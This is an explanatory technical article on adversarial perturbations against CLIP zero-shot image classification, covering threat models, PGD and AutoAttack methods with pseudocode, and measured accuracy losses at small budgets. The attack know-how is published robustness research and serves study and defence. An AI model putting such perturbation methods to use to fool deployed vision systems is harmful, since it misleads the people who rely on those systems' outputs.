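# Adversarial perturbations against CLIP zero-shot image classification

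## How does CLIP classify images, and what counts as an attack on it?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of models that OpenAI first released in January 2021. A CLIP model can sort photographs into categories for which it had no labelled training examples, given only the category names. Small perturbations can make it misclassify images, a finding that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits to Fort (2021). The weakness matters beyond classification because builders of larger systems reuse CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures,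 both contain the original encoder with its weights unchanged.

### From captions to class labels

Each CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings. To compare a picture with a phrase, CLIP computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The magnitudes of the vectors don't affect the result.

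OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, describes the training task: given an image, pick the text that belongs to it out of 32,768 candidates. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the accompanying paper, applies the task in both directions, from image to text and from text to image. For a batch of $n$ images $X_i$ with their texts $T_i$, and with $s$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

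$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(X_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(X_i,T_k)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(X_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(X_k,T_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction approaches 1 when an image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second when a caption lies much closer to its own image than to the other images. Training therefore turns matching embeddings towards each other and mismatched ones away from each other. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in cosine affect the fractions. Training uses no class labels, only the captions, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls "weak semantic supervision".

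A list of classes comes in only when somebody puts the model to use. That person writes a short text for each class, the class prompt, typically "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and runs the prompts through the text encoder once. A new image then gets the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to it. This is zero-shot classification, the zero being the number of training examples for the task. With image encoder $\phi$, text encoder $\psi$ and prompts $t_1,\dots,t_K$, the probability of class $k$ for an image $x$ is

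$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

In this way, the best model in the original paper correctly labelled 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Once the prompts are chosen, their embeddings are constant. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore treat CLIP as an ordinary image classifier whose logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, are the $K$ cosines between the image embedding and the prompt embeddings. An attacker who alters only the image can change these logits only through the image encoder, by moving its output towards or away from the $K$ fixed prompt embeddings.

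### A lead of four hundredths

In the released models, $\tau$ is 0.01. In the original paper, the temperature is learned but its inverse is capped at 100, and the documentation in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository gives the models' output as cosine similarities "times 100".

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 to "a photo of a cat", and there are no other classes. Dividing by 0.01 gives logits of 28 and 24, so the probability of dog is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%, even though the similarities differ by only 0.04. A perturbation that lowers the first similarity by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 makes the classes tie. If it moves each by 0.04 instead, the output is 98% cat.

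The margin, which an attacker has to overcome, is the cosine for the true class minus the highest cosine for any other class. *TIMA* (2024), a method for making CLIP more robust, subtracts the other way round, so a positive value means a mistake. The reported probability is a poor guide to the margin because it also depends on the temperature and the number of classes. A higher temperature would lower the 98% without changing the predicted class. Adding 998 classes with cosines of 0.20 each would lower the probability of dog from 98% to about 74% but leave the margin at 0.04.

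These are ordinary values for CLIP. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean cosine similarity of about 0.30 (30.48 after scaling by 100) for matching images and captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. *CLIPScore* (2021), which used the CLIP model ViT-B/32 to grade captions, found no negative cosines in any of four collections, though it warned that larger models might show a different spread. CLIP seems to distinguish good matches from bad ones within a narrow range of cosines, well below 1.

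Real margins can be smaller than the one in the example. They can be calculated from the printed probabilities, because the margin of a correctly labelled image equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities. In one sample output from OpenAI's repository, CLIP classifies a small photograph into one of 100 classes and gives 65.31% to snake and 12.29% to turtle, a margin of 0.017. In the other sample, the picture is a diagram and the options are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". CLIP gives the right answer 99.3%, but the margin is still only about 0.055, even though the options have little in common.

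*Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) measured the same thing in angles, on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Among images whose class ranking switched under a perturbation, the angles from the image to its top two prompts differed by 0.21 degrees on average, compared with 2.4 degrees in the dog-and-cat example. The average includes only images that switched, so the difference for a typical flower image may well be larger.

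### The budget

An attacker with a free hand could paint a cat over the dog, and then "cat" would be the right answer. So the definition of an attack needs a limit on the change. Most work on CLIP uses the L-infinity norm, which looks only at the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit itself is the budget, written $\varepsilon$. In the notation of Schlarmann and colleagues, an image $z$ is adversarial for an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

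$$\arg\max_k \cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

and $z$ is itself a valid image.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many CLIP models, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In an ordinary image file, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets each value change by at most one brightness step, up or down, and a budget of 2/255 lets it change by at most two.

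One step, 1/255 of the brightness range, is also the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that because 8-bit images discard anything finer, a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences below this limit. An attack at 1/255 is right at the limit, but even in whole steps, roughly $10^{71820}$ different images lie within 1/255 of a single photograph.

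What a stated budget means in practice depends on rounding, pixel scale and which version of the image the attacker edits. Attack programs usually treat pixel values as continuous. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does this too, then rounds to whole brightness steps at the end, and reports that the rounding slightly degrades the result. Rounding is coarse relative to a budget of one step, because it undoes any change of less than half a step. The best-known picture in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper has a budget of 0.007, which is also one brightness step, expressed in the input units of the classifier they attacked. The attacker normally edits the 224 by 224 input, after any resizing, rather than the original photograph.

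The main alternative is an L2 budget, which limits the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Moving all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.52. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.52 could make that change, or could use nearly all of the budget to move two values from one end of the scale to the other. A small L-infinity budget would rule out the second option because it keeps the change faint everywhere. Figures given in different norms are therefore hard to compare without converting them.

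A real adversary would not be limited by either norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-based budgets "highly limited" as models of real threats, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. However, resistance to one-step changes would not show that CLIP resists stickers, rotations or repainted backgrounds.

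### The attacker's aim and knowledge

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to accompany every claim about robustness with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. The perturbation budget specifies what the attacker may change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if CLIP assigns any wrong label, so it only has to push the margin below zero, using whichever wrong prompt is closest. A targeted attack has to make the image more similar to one chosen wrong prompt than to any other prompt, including the true one. The two aims are the same when there are only two classes, but with a thousand classes the targeted attack is harder. It is also more useful to someone who wants a specific false label on an image.

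White-box and black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Studies of CLIP assume less knowledge. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the weights and the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each pixel value), and *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) assumes the attacker also knows the image's true label. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. Some can send it images and read the scores, some get only the final label, and others must compute the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

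In the standard white-box attack on zero-shot CLIP, the attacker knows the model's weights, the list of classes and the wording of the prompts. Anyone can download the weights from OpenAI's repository. Assuming that the attacker also knows the classes and prompts is a stronger assumption, because a company that runs CLIP behind its own service need not publish either. Carlini and colleagues would still assume it. They follow the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public, and they note that a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

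In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the attacker knows the task and its labels, whereas the defender has to harden the model before anyone has chosen a task. This puts the defender at a disadvantage that doesn't arise with a conventional classifier, which has the same classes in training and in use.

### Clean and robust accuracy

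Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share that the model labels correctly both unaltered and under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unaltered is one of the permitted changes.

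A single photograph has $10^{71820}$ allowed changes, too many to check. Researchers instead run an attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation in many small steps, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the number of robust images, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of them. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget can alter an image's label. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, excludes these methods on the grounds that they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.

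In the past, measured robustness has been much higher than true robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks, and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 published defences. Almost all the robust accuracies were lower than originally reported.

Su and Balogh recently tested a defence for CLIP that corrects the image embedding when the model is used. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, the defended model classified 65.55% of attacked images correctly, but only 16.45% of unaltered ones. Its true robust accuracy therefore cannot be above 16.45%, so the result under attack is an overestimate, even without a second attack to confirm it. Su and Balogh explain that the method exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks,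 and they also test it against attackers who know about the defence.

The uncertainty is much smaller for CLIP without any defence. If an attack leaves 1% of images correctly labelled, accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between 0 and 1%. Reaching such a low figure also takes little computation. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three PGD steps per image against an undefended ImageNet classifier of an older type, with a budget of 4/255.

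## How is an adversarial image for CLIP computed?

An attacker computes an adversarial image by keeping CLIP's weights fixed and adjusting the image's pixels to raise a loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower one. The method is older than CLIP, and Fort showed in January 2021, the month of CLIP's release, that it works on CLIP too. CLIP gives the attacker a wider choice of loss than an ordinary classifier because its image encoder outputs a vector, which the attacker can push towards the embedding of a phrase, away from the embedding of a phrase, or away from its original position.

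### From prompts to pixels

The attacker encodes the class prompts once and keeps their embeddings fixed. In each step, the attacker runs the current image through the image encoder, takes the cosines with the $K$ prompts and divides them by the temperature, 0.01, to get logits. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is large when CLIP gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, then gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the image: 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. The attacker keeps only their signs. Where the sign is positive, the pixel value goes up by a fixed step $\alpha$, and where it is negative, the value goes down by $\alpha$. Finally, the attacker clips any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range. In the notation of *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*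 (2025), lightly adapted, the update is

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(z^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(z^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ (the "projection" in projected gradient descent) stands for the clipping. As pseudocode:

```
T = normalise(text_encoder(prompts))        # once, then constant
z = clip(x + random noise in [-eps, eps], 0, 1)
repeat N times:
    logits = normalise(image_encoder(z)) · T / 0.01
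    loss   = cross_entropy(logits, true_class)
    g      = gradient of loss with respect to z
    z      = z + alpha * sign(g)
    z      = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)      # stay within the budget
    z      = clip(z, 0, 1)                  # stay a valid image
return z
```

With a budget of four brightness steps, a pixel value that starts at 100 can range from 96 to 104. If it is at 104 and its gradient is still positive, the update raises it to 105 and clipping returns it to 104. If the gradient has become negative, the update lowers it to 103. A value that starts at 253 can range only from 249 to 255, because 255 is the maximum pixel value.

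Discarding the size of the gradient suits an L-infinity budget because changing one pixel value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, the best attack would move every value to the edge of its range, including those with a tiny gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step of size $\varepsilon$. It takes little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it underestimated how vulnerable models are. The loss isn't linear, so a gradient computed at the original photograph becomes less accurate as the image changes. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

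*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. Mądry and colleagues ran it on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, restarting from up to 100,000 random points around a single image. The loss levelled off after a few steps. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, yet their losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for ordinary networks but badly for some defended ones.

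For CLIP, Su and Balogh used ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255, starting from random noise. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.4 milliseconds per image for ordinary classification with CLIP ViT-B/16 on one consumer graphics card, so ten steps should take a fraction of a second. The resulting perturbation is tailored to a single photograph. An attacker who wants one pattern for all photographs must raise the loss over many images at once.

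### What to maximise

The update rule is the same for every loss, but the losses differ in what the attacker must know. In the table below, $s_k$ is the cosine between the attacked image and prompt $k$, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge s_{(3)}$ are the three highest cosines, and $c$ is the attacker's chosen class.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Needed besides the image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the true class | $-\log p_y$ | true label, all prompts |
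| Cross-entropy toward a target | $\log p_c$ | all prompts |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | $-\dfrac{s_y-\max_{k\neq y}s_k}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$ | true label, all prompts |
| Away from the true prompt | $-s_y$ | the true prompt |
| Towards one target prompt | $s_c$ | the target prompt |
| Label-free | $\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(x)\rVert_2^2$ | nothing |

Cross-entropy on the true class works well because its gradient takes the competing classes into account. A formula in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, can be rearranged for CLIP as

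$$\nabla_z(-\log p_y) = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_z s_k-\nabla_z s_y)$$

Each term raises the score of one wrong class relative to the true class, and is weighted by the probability that CLIP currently gives to that wrong class. At a temperature of 0.01, a wrong class with a cosine of 0.24 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.20, so the wrong classes with the highest cosines have the most influence. Some papers, including *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, write the probabilities without a temperature. Taken literally, this would reduce the ratio from 55 to 1.04, and the attack would push towards all the wrong classes almost equally.

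Minimising $s_y$ alone may not change the label, because the label depends on the margin between the true similarity and the competing ones, which can fall together. For the dog photograph, with cosines of 0.28 to dog and 0.24 to cat, lowering both by 0.05 changes neither the label nor its probability.

Prompts with the same template and related nouns have similar embeddings, so moving an image embedding away from one prompt also moves it away from the others. If the dog and cat prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, moving the image embedding a distance $\eta$ directly away from the dog prompt lowers its similarity to dog by about $\eta$ and its similarity to cat by about $0.9\eta$. The margin between them shrinks by only $0.1\eta$, so closing a margin of 0.04 takes a move of 0.4. If the attacker instead moves the embedding in the direction of the cat embedding minus the dog embedding,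 the margin shrinks by $\sqrt{2-2\times0.9}\,\eta \approx 0.45\eta$, and a move of 0.09 is enough.

Pushing an image towards a single target prompt may also increase its similarity to the true class's prompt, which works against the attack. But this method requires little knowledge. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that their version needs the name of one class but not the list of the others.

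The label-free objective doesn't need any class name. Schlarmann and colleagues maximise the squared distance between the attacked and the clean embedding, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues minimise the cosine between them. Unlike the cosine, the distance also grows when an embedding only gets longer, which has no effect on CLIP's label. Neither version can start from the unaltered photograph, where the distance is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero, so the first step needs some random noise to give it a direction. Because the objective uses no labels, it may move an embedding a long way without moving it into another class. Inkawhich and colleagues used a captioning tool to describe the embeddings of images they had attacked at 16/255. A train became a "bunch of luggage", but most captions kept the original subject. One hamburger became a sandwich, and the captions for hamburgers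 and pizzas gained the word "fractals".

### A worked example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows how these objectives can lead to different results. Each embedding is an arrow of length 1, so only its angle matters. The image, whose true class is dog, points to 0°. The dog prompt points to 10°, the cat prompt to 30° and the truck prompt to −70°. Instead of changing pixels, the attacker turns the image arrow in steps of 10°, up to 25° from its starting angle in either direction. These angles are far larger than the differences between real CLIP prompts, but the procedure is the same.

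In the untargeted attack with cross-entropy, the strongest competitor is cat. Turning the arrow towards positive angles raises cat relative to dog, so the gradient is positive. The arrow moves to 10°, then 20°, then 30°, and clipping brings it back to 25°. It is now 5° from the cat prompt and 15° from the dog prompt, so the label is cat.

*Away from dog only.* The dog prompt lies between the starting image and the cat prompt, so the quickest way to reduce the image's similarity to dog is to turn it towards negative angles, away from both prompts. The arrow ends at −25°. The similarity to dog has fallen much further than in the untargeted attack, but the label is still dog.

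A targeted attack towards truck also turns the arrow towards negative angles, since this raises the probability of truck. At −25° the arrow is 45° from the truck prompt and only 35° from the dog prompt, so the attack fails. At −30° it is equally far from both prompts. With a budget of 35°, the arrow reaches −35° and the label becomes truck.

| Attack | Final angle | Cosine to dog | Cosine to cat | Cosine to truck | Label |
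|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.985 | 0.866 | 0.342 | dog |
| Untargeted, 25° | 25° | 0.966 | 0.996 | −0.087 | cat |
| Away from dog, 25° | −25° | 0.819 | 0.574 | 0.707 | dog |
| Towards truck, 25° | −25° | 0.819 | 0.574 | 0.707 | dog |
| Towards truck, 35° | −35° | 0.707 | 0.423 | 0.819 | truck |

The untargeted attack hardly lowers the image's similarity to the dog prompt. Its first step raises that similarity to exactly 1, because the shortest path to cat passes through the dog prompt's embedding.

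A label-free attack with a budget of 25° could end at either limit, since both are equally far from the start. The label becomes cat if the random noise tips the arrow towards positive angles, and stays dog otherwise.

Su and Balogh's measurements on real images are consistent with this. On ViT-B/32 with a budget of 4/255, the label-free attack left an average of 10.04% of images correctly labelled across six datasets, compared with 0.03% for the ordinary untargeted attack. The share was highest on datasets with few classes, at 25.1% on STL-10 and 17.5% on CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. It was 5.6% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and 3.5% on 102 kinds of flower. Inkawhich and colleagues compared a 20-class and a 100-class selection from ImageNet on six CLIP models, and in every model the share of images still correctly labelled was at least twice as large with 20 classes. With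 all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Nie and colleagues found only 0.1% of images still correct after label-free PGD at 4/255, so an attacker who doesn't know the class list loses little when the list is long.

### How much harder is a targeted attack?

A targeted attacker's chosen class may be far from the true class, like the truck in the example. Su and Balogh describe the untargeted attack as following the "path of least resistance" out of the true class. A targeted attacker usually cannot take that path.

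Su and Balogh also ran a targeted attack with the same budget of 4/255. It left 0.21% of images with their true label, compared with 0.03% for the untargeted attack. These figures understate the difference between the attacks, because an image that lands in any wrong class counts as a success, even if the attacker wanted a different one. They don't report how often CLIP gave the label the attacker chose.

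Inkawhich and colleagues tested attacks towards a chosen class from an easier starting point, images of random noise. They ran 500 steps towards the chosen class, with a smaller term pushing away from the original embedding. With full access to the model, all 1,000 noise images received the chosen label, both when the options were pet breeds and when they were 20 ImageNet classes. Because noise has no true class to leave, this result doesn't show that the chosen class is as easy to reach from a photograph of something else.

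For photographs, the clearest measurement of the extra effort comes from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and contains CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it output exact sentences of their choosing, such as a false warning about the stock market. With a budget of 2/255, they succeeded in 59.3% of 150 attempts using 500 steps, and in all of them using 10,000. With a budget of 4/255, 500 steps were enough to succeed every time. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than forcing one label from a list, so zero-shot classification probably requires far fewer steps. Still, these results suggest that an attack with a small budget can fail simply because the attacker stopped too early.

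### APGD and AutoAttack

With plain PGD, the attacker has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a model look robust. The image jumps back and forth across the best point if the steps are too long, and may never reach it if they are too short. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically, so the user only has to choose the number of steps.

APGD begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel value. It tests whether the attack is still making progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Each update also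 carries over a quarter of the previous movement as momentum, which according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* steadies the direction of an attack from one step to the next.

APGD improves modestly on well-tuned PGD. With cross-entropy, it reduced average accuracy across 43 defended models to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best version of PGD with a fixed step size. Switching APGD's loss to DLR made more difference, reducing average accuracy to 48.5%.

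DLR addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every weight in the cross-entropy gradient is close to 0. Taking the gradient's sign normally fixes this, since a tiny gradient has the same sign as a large one, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, which has no sign. A defender can cause this by accident by training a network with very large logits. On one such model, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% of images correctly classified, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%, although the true accuracy under attack was at most 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, was enough to make the attack work.

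The numerator of DLR is the margin with its sign reversed, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. For cosines of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20, DLR is −0.04/0.08 = −0.5 at any temperature. It rises to 0 when the top two classes tie and becomes positive once the image is misclassified. DLR requires at least three classes, so Schlarmann and colleagues could use only cross-entropy on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. DLR is hardly necessary for undefended CLIP, because a margin of 0.04 gives a logit difference of 4, which is far too small for gradients to round to zero.

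AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy is the general-purpose attack, and the best of the four on defences that add randomness.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, copes with badly scaled logits.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It can still work on some models whose gradients mislead the other attacks.
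- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so useless gradients don't hinder it.

The suite uses targeted attacks to measure untargeted robustness, even if they are harder, because any wrong label counts as a success. The targeted version gets nine attempts, each aimed at a different wrong class, whereas an untargeted attack can get stuck heading for whichever class was nearest at first. On photographs, the targeted form of DLR gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 defended models, in one case by 12 percentage points.

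For each attack, Croce and Hein also recorded the largest gap between its result and that of the best attack on the same model. This gap was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for targeted DLR. On one defended model, Square Attack left 20% of images correctly classified, while the three gradient-based attacks left between 32% and 79%. This suggests that the defence had made the gradients unreliable without removing the adversarial images. Different attacks also succeed on different images. On another model, the best single attack left 31.2% correctly classified, and the four together left 29.4%.

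Studies of CLIP often run only part of AutoAttack but still use that name or a similar one. Schlarmann and colleagues run its two APGD attacks for 100 steps each, and Nie and colleagues run 50 steps of a version they label "AutoAttack (APGD)". Leaving out the rest of the suite hardly matters for CLIP without a defence. In Nie and colleagues' tests on ImageNet at 4/255, every combination of attack and objective reduced accuracy from 63.9% to between 0.0% and 0.1%.

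The attack objective can change how robust a defence appears, and which objective is more effective can depend on the defence. Nie and colleagues tested the defence from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, which perturbs each incoming image again before classifying it. With this defence, CLIP classified 25.4% of images correctly under targeted PGD, but only 2.7% under PGD that reduced the match between the image and its true text. With their own defence, it classified 46.9% correctly under the targeted attack and 60.3% under the other.

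## How much accuracy does CLIP lose at one or two 255ths?

CLIP loses nearly all of its accuracy at 1/255 and loses the rest at 2/255. For ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 62.2% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 0.0% under attack at 1/255. Other studies find a few per cent left at 1/255. Most of this seems to come from weaker attacks and from how researchers prepare the images, and AutoAttack removes nearly all of it.

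### The sixteen datasets

Most studies of CLIP average over about sixteen datasets, because a single dataset can't show whether the loss is general. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet and 15 other datasets to test TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images. They reported that it raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average. Later studies use much the same collection.

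In the version used for *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, six datasets contain images of everyday objects: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10, Caltech101 and Caltech256. Four require finer distinctions between pet breeds, kinds of flower, dishes or car models. SUN397 contains scenes, and Country211 contains photographs labelled by the country where they were taken. The other four are specialised: aircraft types, satellite images (EuroSAT), textures (DTD) and tissue slides (PCAM).

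*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* uses TinyImageNet, a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes, instead of Country211. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) drops Country211 and PCAM and adds two sets of sketches and other renderings of ImageNet classes. Schlarmann and colleagues use ImageNet and 13 other datasets.

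These substitutions affect the averages because every dataset has the same weight, however hard it is for CLIP. CLIP labels only 15.25% of clean Country211 images correctly, so no attack can lower its accuracy there by more than about 15 points, compared with 96 on STL10. The first two studies in this comparison have clean averages of 61.51% and 64.45%, and replacing Country211 with TinyImageNet accounts for about 2.7 of the 2.9 points between them.

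### Accuracy at each budget

The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP without defences, under white-box, untargeted attacks. A dash means the study has no figure for that budget.

| Study | Model | Test images | Attack and steps | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | two APGD attacks, 100 each | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
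| same | ViT-B/32 | 13 other datasets | same | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| same | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | same | 74.9 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| same | ViT-L/14 | 13 other datasets | same | 73.1 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | probably ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | PGD, 10 | 59.69 | 1.15 | – | 0.00 |
| same | same | 16 datasets | PGD, 10 | 61.51 | 2.70 | – | 0.09 |
| *Calibrating Uncertainty* | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | PGD, 100 | 59.15 | 0.48 | – | – |
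| same | ViT-B/32 | 16 datasets | PGD, 100 | 64.45 | 3.46 | – | – |
| same | ViT-B/32 | 16 datasets | AutoAttack | 64.45 | 0.51 | – | – |
| same | ViT-B/16 | 16 datasets | AutoAttack | 63.72 | 0.01 | – | – |

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* doesn't name its CLIP model, but it is almost certainly ViT-B/32. Its clean accuracies are within a tenth of a point of those *Calibrating Uncertainty* reports for ViT-B/32 on nine of the 15 datasets the two papers share.

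At 2/255, ViT-L/14's accuracy falls to 0.0% on 13 of the 14 datasets Schlarmann and colleagues tested, and to 0.1% on the other, a set of sketches. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset, so 0.1% is one correctly classified sketch, and a score of zero is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Cui and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy for ViT-B/32 at the same budget, with an average of 0.35% across 16 datasets and each dataset between 0.08% and 0.63%. The difference is too small to matter in practice.

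### Which images survive at 1/255?

Results at 1/255 differ widely between datasets. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Caltech101, STL10 and Caltech256 together contribute nearly four fifths of the 2.70% average. The next table compares ten datasets. The clean accuracies and the last two columns are from *Calibrating Uncertainty*, and the 10-step figures are from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*.

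| Dataset | Classes | Original image size | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 10 | 96 × 96 | 97.03 | 11.0 | 23.64 | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 88.03 | 0.74 | 9.57 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 60.45 | 0.26 | 3.07 | 1.11 |
| Caltech101 | 101 | varies | 85.32 | 14.67 | 5.65 | 0.10 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | varies | 81.73 | 8.47 | 7.19 | 0.26 |
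| DTD (textures) | 47 | varies | 40.64 | 2.98 | 2.22 | 0.19 |
| Pets | 37 | varies | 87.41 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies | 59.15 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 10 | 64 × 64 | 42.66 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| PCAM (tissue) | 2 | 96 × 96 | 52.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An attack can push CLIP's accuracy well below chance. Random guessing on PCAM would be right 50% of the time, but CLIP under attack is right only about 0.1% of the time, because the attacker knows the correct label and steers the image away from it. CLIP's accuracy on clean PCAM images is 52%, barely better than guessing, so the attack removes very little real ability.

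Having few classes doesn't reliably protect CLIP, even though it gives the attacker fewer wrong prompts to aim for. CLIP loses all its accuracy on PCAM and EuroSAT, which have two and ten classes, but keeps the most under the 10-step attack on Caltech101, which has about a hundred. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness either. CLIP does slightly better on clean pet images than on clean Caltech101 images, but far worse on attacked ones.

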